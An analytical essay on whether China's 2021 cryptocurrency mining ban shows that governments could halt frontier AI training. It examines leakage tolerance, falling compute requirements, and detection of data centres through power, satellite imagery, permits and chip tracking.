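# Why cryptocurrency mining crackdowns understate the difficulty of halting frontier AI training

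## Mining, AI training and the argument from one to the other

Cryptocurrency mining and the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models both use buildings full of specialised chips that run around the clock and consume large amounts of electricity. In 2021 the Chinese government banned mining throughout the country. The ban is relevant to AI policy because some researchers and legislators want governments to be able to stop the training of the most capable AI models, which they fear could escape human control or help people build weapons. The argument is that a state able to shut down one computing industry could shut down another. The strength of this argument depends on what a mine and a training run physically consist of, and on what stopping each involves.

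### What a mine does

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Its users share a ledger, the blockchain, and need a way to decide who adds the next block of transactions. The most common way is proof of work, in which computers compete to solve a puzzle and the winner adds the block and earns new coins. In Bitcoin's version, a machine combines the proposed block's data with an arbitrary number, runs the result through a function whose output looks random, and checks whether the output falls below a target. If it doesn't, the machine changes the number and tries again.

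Guessing once doesn't make the next guess more likely to succeed, so a miner's expected income depends only on how many guesses it makes. Hashrate is the number of puzzle guesses per second made by a single machine, a country or the whole network. A miner with hashrate *h* in a network with total hashrate *H* wins, on average, a share *h/H* of the blocks.

Because of that formula, miners want as many guesses as possible for each unit of electricity, so Bitcoin miners use ASICs, chips built for one task and useful for little else. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026), an economics paper on the industry's energy use, describes farms that often consist of modular containers placed wherever power is cheap and reliable. A site also needs a fast network link, because delay lowers the chance of winning the race for a block and so costs money. Most mining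 takes place through pools, groups of miners who combine their hashrate and share the rewards so that their income is steadier. Engineering estimates of Bitcoin's electricity consumption vary widely but put it near that of the Netherlands.

### What a training run does

A modern AI model consists of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A training run is the long computation that sets them. At each step, the chips process a batch of examples, measure how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and compute a small correction to every weight. Each correction starts from the weights left by the last one, so the work accumulates, whereas mining guesses don't build on one another. Thousands of chips divide each step and must exchange results over very fast links before starting the next, while mining ASICs can work independently.

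Training continues in later stages after the first long pass through the data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. These stages are also part of the training run, so a government that stopped only the first pass would leave much of the work unaffected.

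Frontier AI training means runs at or near the largest scale and highest capability of their time. In 2025, such a run took more than 100,000 AI chips running continuously for months, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page by If Anyone Builds It, a website that argues for stopping work on superintelligence. Each chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so the largest data centres, with several hundred thousand chips, use as much as a small city. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training a frontier model.

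Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. One bill before the U.S. Congress sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips reach that threshold in about 29 days, and 100,000 chips in about three. A limit at that level would cover runs well below the frontier.

A training run produces a file of model weights. For the largest openly available models, Barnett notes, this file is about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Running a finished model to answer queries, called inference, takes only a small cluster of chips. A mine that has operated for three months has already produced its coins and has nothing further to deliver, whereas a training run of the same length leaves behind a model that other people can copy, use and train further.

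### Crackdowns and halts

A mining crackdown is a government order ending mining in a territory, together with the means of enforcing it. The standard case is China's in 2021, because China had most of the world's Bitcoin mining, about 65% in April 2020 according to a University of Cambridge estimate cited by Fortune (2021). On 21 May 2021, a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a crackdown. The provinces that hosted nearly all of the industry followed within a month: Inner Mongolia on 25 May, Xinjiang on 9 June, Yunnan on 12 June and Sichuan on 18 June. Sichuan ordered local electricity companies to find mining projects and stop supplying them immediately. George and colleagues show that recorded mining in China fell to zero in July and August, but by December the country was back at 21% of the world total, according to Fortune (2022).

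The AI equivalent of a mining ban is a halt, meaning a government-ordered stop to frontier AI training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) uses the word more broadly, to include limits on running existing models. The narrower sense makes the comparison fairer, since a mining ban also targets one activity and leaves other computing alone. Even in this sense, "halt" covers three quite different undertakings.

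The smallest kind of halt is an emergency stop to one training run, where the authorities learn something alarming about the model and want the machines off within hours. Barnett and colleagues treat emergency shutdown separately from their other measures and consider it fairly straightforward technically as long as the system remains inside data centres. The legal powers are less developed. The closest American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system after a serious incident, such as unintended conduct by the system that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage. An appeal would not suspend the order, and defying it could cost the company $20 million a day. But the bill does not mention training runs, and it applies only to companies that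 already offer the system to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A developer whose only such system was still in training would seem to fall outside it.

A national halt covers every frontier run in one country. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026, amid calls from industry and government for a pause, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would forbid anyone to train, modify or fine-tune systems at or above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Recklessly violating certain provisions could bring up to 20 years in prison. Both chambers' versions went to committee, and neither is law.

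An international halt tries to cover every country that matters. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of training and stop dangerous research. Much of the design deals with verification, because the parties would not trust one another. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. The case for such an agreement is that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so restraint lasts only if countries can check on one another.

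China's mining ban most closely resembles a national halt to AI training. It was far broader than a halt to a single training run, and it involved no treaty. Iran and Russia also restricted mining, mainly to protect their grids, but each country acted separately rather than under a joint ban with inspectors. The precedent therefore provides some fairly direct evidence about national halts and much less about international ones.

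### The argument from precedent

Written out, the inference from mining to AI has three lines:

1. States have stopped large-scale computing, as China did in 2021.
2. Frontier AI training is large-scale computing.
3. So states could stop frontier AI training.

The wording is a reconstruction and belongs to no particular author. Little published work seems to make the comparison directly. The closest is the paper by George and colleagues, who ask whether their findings on mining carry over to industries such as AI, but they study how much carbon pollution a ban prevents, not whether it makes anyone safer from a dangerous model. People who design halts tend to use other precedents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button", draws on nuclear non-proliferation and on the coordination of vaccines during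 the pandemic. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early paper on verifying limits on training, builds on work that drew lessons from nuclear arms control.

The second premise is hard to dispute. The first is true if "stopped" means a steep and sudden fall, but doubtful if it means an end. Even if both are true, the conclusion does not follow, because two things in the same broad class can respond differently to the same measure. Water puts out burning timber but spreads burning oil. The argument needs a further premise, usually unstated, that whatever made mining stoppable is also present in AI training.

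The word "could" is also ambiguous. On a weak reading, a sufficiently determined state could stop frontier training if it accepted the necessary sacrifices, which is probably true regardless of what happened to Bitcoin. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives reasons that do not mention mining: advanced training needs many chips, large numbers of chips are detectable and easy to count, and few companies supply them. On a strong reading, a state could stop training with roughly the effort and success of China's mining ban. The ban is informative about difficulty only on the strong reading, so that is the one worth testing. The weak reading may still be true even if the strong one is false.

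The strength of an argument from analogy depends on which similarities and differences between the two cases bear on its conclusion. Mining and AI training both use a lot of electricity continuously, which is relevant because power lines and meters help inspectors find a site, and the state can cut its supply. They differ in the calculations their chips perform. That difference is irrelevant to a power cut, which stops both kinds of chip, but it may be the whole problem for an inspector who has to tell forbidden work from permitted work.

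Each difference between mining and AI training therefore has to be judged task by task, both for whether it matters and for whether it helps or hinders the AI regulator. Some differences help with one task and hinder another. A training site that draws as much power as a small city is easier to find than a shed full of ASICs, but its owner can likely mount a stronger legal defence.

### Five tasks

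"Stopping" a run hides at least five separate jobs:

1. **Find the sites.** The government must learn where the machines are and which of them are doing the banned work.
2. **Issue an order that holds.** Someone with authority must order the stop, the recipients must obey, and neither a court nor a change of political mind may undo it too soon.
3. **Switch off.** The computation must actually cease.
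4. **Keep the run stopped.** The operator must not quietly start again on the same machines, whether from the beginning or from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's full state.
5. **Prevent it from moving.** Neither the machines nor the work may continue somewhere else.

People who speak of an "off switch" usually mean the third task, which may be the easiest of the five. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study, distinguishes a switch, which is a device, from stopping, which is an institutional practice that settles who may act and on what evidence. Its opening case shows how the second task can go when the third is trivial. On 12 June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department directed Anthropic, an AI developer, to suspend access by any foreign national to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It complied but disputed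 the order, and access was back by 1 July, after the company had trained a new safeguard. The government never published the directive or stated its legal basis, and Congress has enacted no law specifying who may order an AI system to stop. The episode is only indirect evidence about halting training, because it concerned access to finished models. It suggests that one large company will obey an abrupt order, at least when the interruption lasts less than three weeks.

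The importance of each task depends on the kind of halt. In an emergency stop to a known run, the first task may already be done, and speed in the second and third matters most. A government enforcing a national halt has to manage the first four tasks within its borders, but its jurisdiction limits what it can do about the fifth. In an international halt, an operator gains little by moving from one member country to another, and the greater concern is hidden sites and countries that never joined.

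A task is decisive for a given halt if failure in it defeats the halt even when the other four succeed. The mining precedent *understates the difficulty* of a halt if at least one decisive task is harder for AI than the mining record suggests. This can be true even if some tasks, perhaps most of them, are easier for AI than they were for mining, and it does not imply that a halt is impossible. Showing that AI and mining differ is not enough to establish it, because the difference has to make a decisive task harder. The five tasks also cannot be assessed entirely separately. A government that can see every large site will find it easier to notice when one of them starts up again, so an advantage in the first task can offset part of a disadvantage in the fourth.

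Whether a crackdown fails also depends on how much of the activity can continue without defeating its purpose. If an operator secretly keeps a tenth of the original chips running, a policy meant to save electricity still achieves most of its aim. The same tenth could defeat a halt on AI training, depending on what those chips could still train.

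## How much leakage each kind of ban can tolerate

Leakage is the part of a banned activity that survives the ban, whether covertly, abroad or in another form. The residual share is the fraction of the original computing power that still does the banned work after the ban. China's mining ban caused a steep fall in mining but left a substantial residual share, so it can be judged a success or a failure depending on what it was meant to achieve.

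### What the ban did inside China

China restricted cryptocurrency trading in 2017 but left mining alone until 2021. Inner Mongolia acted first, in February 2021, with draft guidelines that opposed new projects but let existing mines continue. The State Council committee's statement of 21 May went much further, and by 18 June all four main mining provinces had issued orders to carry it out. George and colleagues describe orders that varied in scope. Xinjiang's applied to mining at industrial plants, Yunnan's energy bureau threatened to cut power to firms that broke the rules and to close them, and Sichuan also barred local authorities from approving new mines.

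The effect was visible from outside China because anyone can estimate Bitcoin's total hashrate from the public record of how quickly miners find blocks. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021) reported that the total fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's earlier share. Rauchs was writing for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, whose map of mining by country is the standard source and put China's share at zero for July and August.

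George and colleagues measured the effect on electricity use with a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in the four mining provinces after May 2021 with the change in the rest of China. Their regression controls for each province's seasonal pattern and long-run trend, the weather, and anything that affected all provinces in the same month, such as a move in the Bitcoin price. They estimate that consumption fell by 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a month in each mining province, about 5% of its earlier level. The total across the four provinces was 4,679 GWh a month, or 0.59% of national electricity use, about as much as Portugal consumes.

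The design depends on the two groups having moved in parallel before the ban, and they had. The result held after controlling for COVID-19 lockdowns and for the energy-target warnings that Beijing sent to nine provinces that June. Four provinces is a small treated group for this method, but a second method, which builds a weighted comparison group, gave a similar, slightly smaller figure. The electricity data run to July 2023, so the estimate averages over many months in which mining had partly returned, as well as the summer when recorded mining was zero.

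Sichuan is the exception, with no measurable fall. George and colleagues suggest that its government enforced the ban more leniently at first, or that miners continued in secret with power from small off-grid dams. The second explanation seems weaker, since power hidden from regulators would presumably be missing from the official consumption figures too.

### The zero and the rebound

In September 2021, China's recorded hashrate jumped from zero to 30.47 exahashes per second (EH/s; one exahash is a billion billion guesses), which was 22% of the world total. In January 2022 the share was 21%, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Both the zero and the jump are somewhat misleading because of how Cambridge makes its map.

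A mining pool sees the IP address of every miner that connects to it. Several large pools add up their members' hashrate by location and pass the totals to Cambridge. These pools hold only 32–38% of the world's hashrate, so Cambridge's map is accurate only if other miners are distributed across countries in the same way. IP addresses must also show where the machines are. A miner in China who routes traffic through a server in another country drops out of the Chinese total. In August 2021, Ireland and Germany together accounted for over 9% of recorded hashrate, though Rauchs knew of little or no evidence that mining was growing in either country.

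The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks a non-trivial share of Chinese miners probably kept running through the summer behind foreign servers, then grew confident enough to use local ones. Miners could hardly have built hidden sites for 30 EH/s within a month. So China's hash rate probably fell without reaching zero, then recovered more gradually than reported. The fall was certainly large, though, because a machine that is still mining adds to the worldwide hash rate even if its location is disguised, and the worldwide rate dropped by more than a third.

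The 21% is China's share of the world's mining, not the share of its own earlier mining that remained after the ban. By Cambridge's figures, China had about 40 EH/s in January 2022. The June collapse had removed 38% of a network of roughly 150 to 190 EH/s, or about 57 to 72 EH/s. If those numbers are roughly right, at least half of China's former hashrate was running there again within eight months of the ban.

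Later estimates come from Hashrate Index, an industry data service. They are not strictly comparable with Cambridge's because they combine pool data with data on trade in mining machines and the spread of the software that runs on them (Hashrate Index, *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Hashrate Index, October 2025) put China at 14.1% of global hashrate, about 145 EH/s. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* adds evidence that does not depend on internet addresses. Canaan, a maker of mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that much of the province's energy cannot be sent elsewhere, so people use it for mining. By the third quarter of 2026, China's share had fallen to 12.2%, or 115 EH/s (Philpot, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2026). Philpot attributes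 the fall to continuing enforcement in Xinjiang, though low Bitcoin prices were shrinking mining almost everywhere at the time.

China's 14% share of global mining amounts to 145 EH/s, which is about what the entire world's network produced in January 2021 and at least double what China lost that June. Mining in China now has more computing power than it had before the ban. Its electricity use need not have grown as much, because newer machines make more guesses per unit of electricity, and the ban may still be saving a good deal of electricity.

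### Aggregate goals and threshold goals

The Chinese government's stated reasons for the ban included carbon emissions and the electricity supply. Both depend on the total amount of mining, so closing any site helps, and it hardly matters which one. If a share *f* of the activity survives, the ban has delivered 1 − *f* of its possible benefit. Mining that moved abroad offset about a third of the electricity saved in China, but the other two-thirds was still a net saving.

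A halt to frontier AI training usually has a threshold goal, which is that nobody trains a model above some level of capability. Its success depends on the largest run that survives, however many smaller sites are closed. Suppose a dangerous model takes 20,000 chips and three months to train, and a country has 100,000 such chips. If enforcement shuts down 79,000 and misses 21,000 in one building, it saves 79% of the electricity, but the halt fails because the remaining chips are enough to train the model. If inspectors missed 19,000 instead, the electricity saving would rise only to 81%, but the halt would hold for the time being.

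Late discovery also does more harm under a threshold goal. Finding a hidden mine after a year still ends its emissions that day, and the year's damage is proportional to the mine's size. But if inspectors find a hidden training cluster after the run has finished, they may be too late altogether, because the weights already exist. Ordinary training leaves copies of them on many chips and in saved files, and Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model an unsolved problem.

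Whether a ban has an aggregate goal depends on the government's purpose, not on the technology. A state that restricted AI training to spare its power grid would have such a goal and could tolerate one hidden cluster. The people who propose halts mostly have in mind a goal that one hidden cluster could defeat.

### How long a surviving cluster takes to catch up

In the example, 19,000 chips were too few only "for the time being" because the computation needed for a given capability falls each year as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. Let *g* be the factor by which the required computation shrinks in a year.

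Suppose the last frontier run before the halt needed an amount of computation *C*, and one cluster survives with a share *f* of the power that run used. In the time the original run took, the surviving cluster can perform *fC*. After *t* years of progress, the same capability requires only *C*/*gᵗ*. The cluster has caught up with the halted frontier when *fC* = *C*/*gᵗ*, which gives

*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*)

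The table shows the result in years.

| Surviving share *f* | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.21 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

The first row is near the low end of the residual share calculated above, and the second uses China's share of world mining in January 2022 as a sample value. Because of the logarithm, better enforcement adds less time than one might hope. Cutting the residue from 21% to 1% requires catching about 95% of what the first effort missed, but at *g* = 3 it adds less than three years.

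A hidden AI cluster could train better models every year on the same chips, but a hidden mine that keeps the same machines earns a smaller share of the rewards as other miners add capacity. A miner's income depends on its share of the total hashrate, and that total rose from about 149 EH/s in January 2021 to a peak of about 1,066 EH/s in December 2025. A hidden mine that never replaced its machines would have lost roughly six-sevenths of its share over that period.

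The formula leaves out several things, some of which favour the regulator. It assumes that the surviving chips are in one place, with links fast enough for a single run. The operator also needs data and skilled staff. The formula gives the date when a run of the original length could begin, so the model would arrive some months later, although an operator could start sooner and train for longer. If the dangerous capability lies beyond the frontier at the time of the halt and needs ten times the computation, that adds about two years at *g* = 3. However, an operator able to buy newer chips would catch up faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which on a constant budget would shorten the 1.4 years to about 1.1.

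The assumption that matters most is that efficiency keeps improving during the halt and that the hidden operator gets the benefit.

### How fast efficiency improves, and whether a halt would slow it

Several estimates of *g* are around 3 or 4. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses 3, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three more estimates. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the requirement halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that it falls about fourfold a year, and a study of the prices of openly available models put *g* at about 3.

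*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, gives a far higher figure. The calculation takes a level of benchmark performance, finds each model that reached it with less training computation than any earlier one, and fits a line through them. Averaging the slopes from many levels, with subjective weights, gives a halving of the required computation every two months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a similar check that requires at least three models for each line. A commenter on the MIRI piece thought 60 was too high and 3 too low, and found drops of 16 to 26 times a year at some levels reasonable, if perhaps slightly high.

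Part of the gap comes from what each method counts. Estimates based on pretraining alone miss the gains from later stages of training and from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A hidden team trying to match the existing frontier could use both, especially if the halt left finished models in service. For that team a value above 3 seems more realistic, though how far above is unknown. Distillation would help the team much less in going past the frontier.

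All these rates come from years when the industry was growing rapidly, and a halt would end that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect *g* to fall. It estimates that 88% of the efficiency gains it could account for between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes, the switch from an older network design to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The benefits of both grow with the scale of training, and the computation used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year over the same period. The apparently steady progress may therefore be largely a result of bigger runs, in which case stopping those runs would slow it. A small hidden cluster would also gain less from such methods than a large one.

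In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) accepts that some of the most consequential ideas need testing at scale. But he also cites Barnett's 2025 finding that developers had produced about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large openly available models, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Halting only large runs would probably reduce *g*, but not to 1, the value at which progress stops. If AI systems take over much of the research, they could also speed it up, and they are harder to find than human researchers.

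### Counting chips and restricting research

The formula compares the surviving cluster with the size of one frontier run, but governments are more likely to know what share of all chips they have under control. That share can rise without reducing the number of untracked chips. In a country with one million AI chips, 98% coverage leaves 20,000 untracked. If the stock grows to ten million and coverage improves to 99.8%, 20,000 are still untracked. Barnett's range for training a frontier model starts at 10,000 chips, so in both cases enough hardware for a frontier run could remain outside the system.

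This is why Barnett argues that the absolute quantity of untracked chips can undermine a halt even when most chips are easy to watch. He acknowledges that the vast majority of chips, weighted by performance, now sit in relatively few large data centres. But the number in smaller countries is growing quickly, smugglers leave no proper records, and governments may stockpile chips ahead of a ban or refuse to open military sites. The Chinese mining figures show how a small share can mislead, because China's 14% of the network in 2025 was equal to nearly all of the network of early 2021.

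Barnett treats falling requirements as a separate problem that compounds the first. As requirements fall, the authorities have to keep lowering the legal limit on training, and ever smaller groups of untracked chips become dangerous. At the extreme, a single consumer graphics card would be enough, though he thinks control through hardware would probably become infeasible well before requirements fell that far.

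Rearranging the delay formula shows that a halt lasting *T* years can tolerate a residue of at most *g* to the power −*T*. At *g* = 3, a five-year halt can tolerate a surviving cluster with about 0.4% of the frontier cluster's power. For a ten-year halt, the limit is under two chips in 100,000. Any trend is unlikely to hold for that long, but no inspectorate could promise anything near that level of control. A long halt therefore has to lower *g* as well as *f*.

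Scher reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. AI progress depends on computation, algorithms and data, so if governments restrict only computation, advances in the other two will keep weakening the halt. He therefore argues that a lasting halt must also restrict research, and lists 28 ways to check compliance, from whistleblowers to reviews of training code. In one of them, inspectors would examine every run on declared clusters for unfamiliar methods, to stop a covert group from developing an idea on a few hidden chips and then scaling it up in someone else's large data centre.

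Some of what Scher reports is encouraging for regulators. The people able to advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and criminal penalties would deter most of them. He informally guesses that frontier research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If effort fell tenfold and progress slowed in proportion, the 1.4 years in the table would become 14. That estimate is probably too long, because covert teams would start with published ideas that nobody had fully exploited. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem, and he remains uncertain overall how easily countries could verify such limits.

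The mining ban needed nothing like this. Canaan told Reuters that researching, making and selling mining machines remains legal in China. Better machines don't defeat a policy meant to save electricity, but a halt on AI training can fail because of better training methods, even if no one acquires more chips.

### Short halts and scattered chips

By these calculations, a short halt can tolerate much more leakage than a long one. For a halt of six months, the tolerable residue is 58% of the frontier cluster's power at *g* = 3, 41% at *g* = 6, and still 13% at *g* = 60. If a government wanted half a year to test a worrying model or write safety rules, its halt could succeed even if it missed a cluster that would ruin a ten-year ban. This fits Barnett's view that limits on research become necessary when governments want to restrain progress for "more than a few months". The pause in Casar's bill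 has no fixed length, so nobody could calculate its tolerance beforehand.

An emergency stop to one dangerous run is even less vulnerable to leakage. Other companies' training does not count as leakage, because the order does not cover it. Chips hidden elsewhere do not count either, unless someone there has a copy of the run to continue from.

The 21% example also assumed that all the surviving chips were in one place, but Cambridge describes China's underground miners as small and geographically scattered. Scattering did them little harm because their machines, unlike the chips in a training run, did not need to exchange results. If the same 21% were divided equally among twenty separate sites, each would have about 1% of the frontier cluster's power, and the delay at *g* = 3 would be about four years instead of 1.4. For a threshold goal, breaking up the large clusters therefore helps a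 great deal, even if many of the chips are never found.

How much leakage a training halt can tolerate depends on whether operators can join small unmonitored sites together over ordinary internet connections. Barnett lists this kind of distributed training among the main ways to get around a halt, and both leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish methods for it. He suggests that capping the total memory of any unmonitored cluster might be enough to prevent it. If it weren't, governments would have to monitor smaller clusters and inspect many more sites.

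## Finding the sites and recognising the training

A government must find the machines before it can stop a cryptocurrency mine or a training run. Frontier training sites are easier to find than mines were, because they have to be much larger.

### How large a useful site has to be

Mining has almost no minimum size, and the owner of a single machine can join a pool. One modern ASIC draws roughly 3 kW, about as much as an electric kettle. It earns as many coins in a garage with ten machines as in a warehouse with ten thousand, though the garage owner probably pays more for electricity.

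A training run has a minimum size set by its deadline. If the run takes *C* operations in total, must finish in time *T*, and uses chips that each sustain *s* useful operations a second, the number of chips is

*N* = *C* / (*s* × *T*)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the limit in Casar's bill, would need about 79,000 chips to finish in six months (about 15.8 million seconds). This assumes each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, roughly an H100's rate in practice. At 1.4 kW per chip, including servers and cooling, the site would draw about 110 MW, more than 30,000 times as much as the single mining machine.

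Newer inputs change this figure by a factor of two at most. Using the overheads that Epoch AI's *Methodology* derives from a recent Nvidia server would raise it to between 115 and 135 MW. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's peak speed. A run that achieved the full speedup would need only 40,000 chips and 55 MW. Chinese chips would raise the figure. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about the computing power of 81,000 H100s, nearly the same as the cluster in the example, but its computing hardware needs 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

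The size of the run matters much more. A run at the bill's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, finished in six months, needs only about 1,600 chips and 2.2 MW, the size of a modest mining farm. Better training methods also shrink the site. After three years at *g* = 3, about 2,900 chips and 4 MW would match the original 110 MW run. Without a halt, developers' increasingly large runs hide this effect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that on current trends the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

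### Signals of a large site

A load of 110 MW usually needs a substation, and the utility supplying it must know about the load well before the chips run. In Memphis, the utility published a labelled satellite image of the substations at Colossus, a data centre built by the AI developer xAI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how analysts could then estimate the capacity of a third substation from its size. It was roughly as large as one rated at 150 MW, which is consistent with the utility later saying that xAI had asked for another 150 MW.

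In satellite images, Epoch AI distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse by its combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation. In one case, its researchers knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

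Heat can be used to estimate a site's capacity, because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat and the equipment that removes it mostly stands outdoors. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Thermal images from drones also help to show when a site has started operating. But estimates based on cooling equipment can be badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an unrealistic 1.5 GW for the building. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

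Building permits reveal plans before there is much to photograph. In the United States, backup generators normally require an air quality permit, which gives their number and capacity. But permits can be wrong: xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, and aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. Company announcements can also be wrong. The builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced the same month that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations.

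These signals build up over a long period. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so the authorities have a good chance of noticing a new one before it can train anything. They would have much less warning of a cryptocurrency mine housed in shipping containers. According to the federation's report, satellite images work well for following construction, but poorly for finding sites from scratch or tracking activity inside them once they are built.

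Chip sales provide evidence that doesn't depend on seeing the site. A handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and Barnett thinks tracking new production would be considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than trying to find secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow. Inspectors could count the chips in declared buildings and install cameras to check that none were removed. A more advanced system would verify each chip's rough location from how quickly it responded to servers around the world. Barnett and colleagues rate shipment tracking and inspections as technically ready, but location checks built into the chips as far from ready.

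Staff can also reveal frontier AI training, a signal that mining largely lacks. Running a mine takes no rare expertise, but few people can advance frontier AI, and Barnett suggests that a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Employees can also report what they see, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work well and have strong precedent.

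The authorities looking for mines have fewer of these signals to work with. They can ask power companies for customers whose consumption is unusually high and hardly changes between day and night, as Sichuan did when it told its utilities to find mining projects. That works for a large farm, but a few machines can go unnoticed among a factory's other loads, and a mine powered by a private dam doesn't appear in the utility's records. Network addresses also help, because a miner must exchange data with a pool or the rest of the network to earn anything. That traffic identifies mining even if a foreign server disguises the location. An AI regulator can't rely on such traffic, because a training run inside one building doesn't need to send anything out until it has finished.

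### What Epoch AI's survey finds and misses

Epoch AI's public survey of data centres is a fair test of how much outsiders can find without legal powers. According to *AI data centers*, the September 2026 edition covered 86 sites, which Epoch AI estimated to hold 44% of the world's AI computing power. For November, its ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), puts an Amazon site at New Carlisle, used by Anthropic, first at about 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2, in Tennessee, second at about 946 MW. These figures are the capacity of the computing hardware, before cooling, and a site doesn't necessarily use all of it. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

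About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 110 MW could easily have between about 80 and 150 MW. These estimates are accurate enough to identify a building that could house a frontier run, but not to check compliance with a precise limit.

Coverage is the larger problem. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the sites it knew of held 46% of the total computing power implied by chip sales, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. This comparison lets it estimate how much it has missed without knowing where any of it is. Most of the remainder is probably not secret, because the survey concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and on those of at least about 100 MW, and most of its entries are in the United States. A government could order owners to declare the sites the survey has missed.

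The missing sites still hold a large amount of computing. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing worldwide uses tens of gigawatts. If the total were 20 GW, and the missing sites used power in proportion to their computing, their 54% share could power nearly a hundred clusters like the one in the example. Much of this computing must be in buildings too small for such a run, though how much is unknown.

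### Sites off the grid and off the record

Some developers want to generate their own electricity, which would weaken the signal from the grid. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the largest projects proposed in 2025 were multi-gigawatt campuses with plans for their own off-grid power. A utility would have no connection request to report. But a power station of that size is easy to spot, and in the United States gas turbines need an air quality permit. Epoch AI also expects nearly every large data centre to connect to the grid eventually, even if it starts on its own generators. For ordinary commercial sites, on-site power therefore seems to replace the grid signal with another one.

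State secrecy hinders detection more because it affects several kinds of record at once. A military site may have no published permits and appear in no public sales data, and its staff may face prison for talking. Satellites can still photograph the buildings, but an unexplained 110 MW building on a military base could have several purposes. This matters most for an international halt, because a government enforcing a national one presumably knows what its own military has built, although it may choose to exempt those sites.

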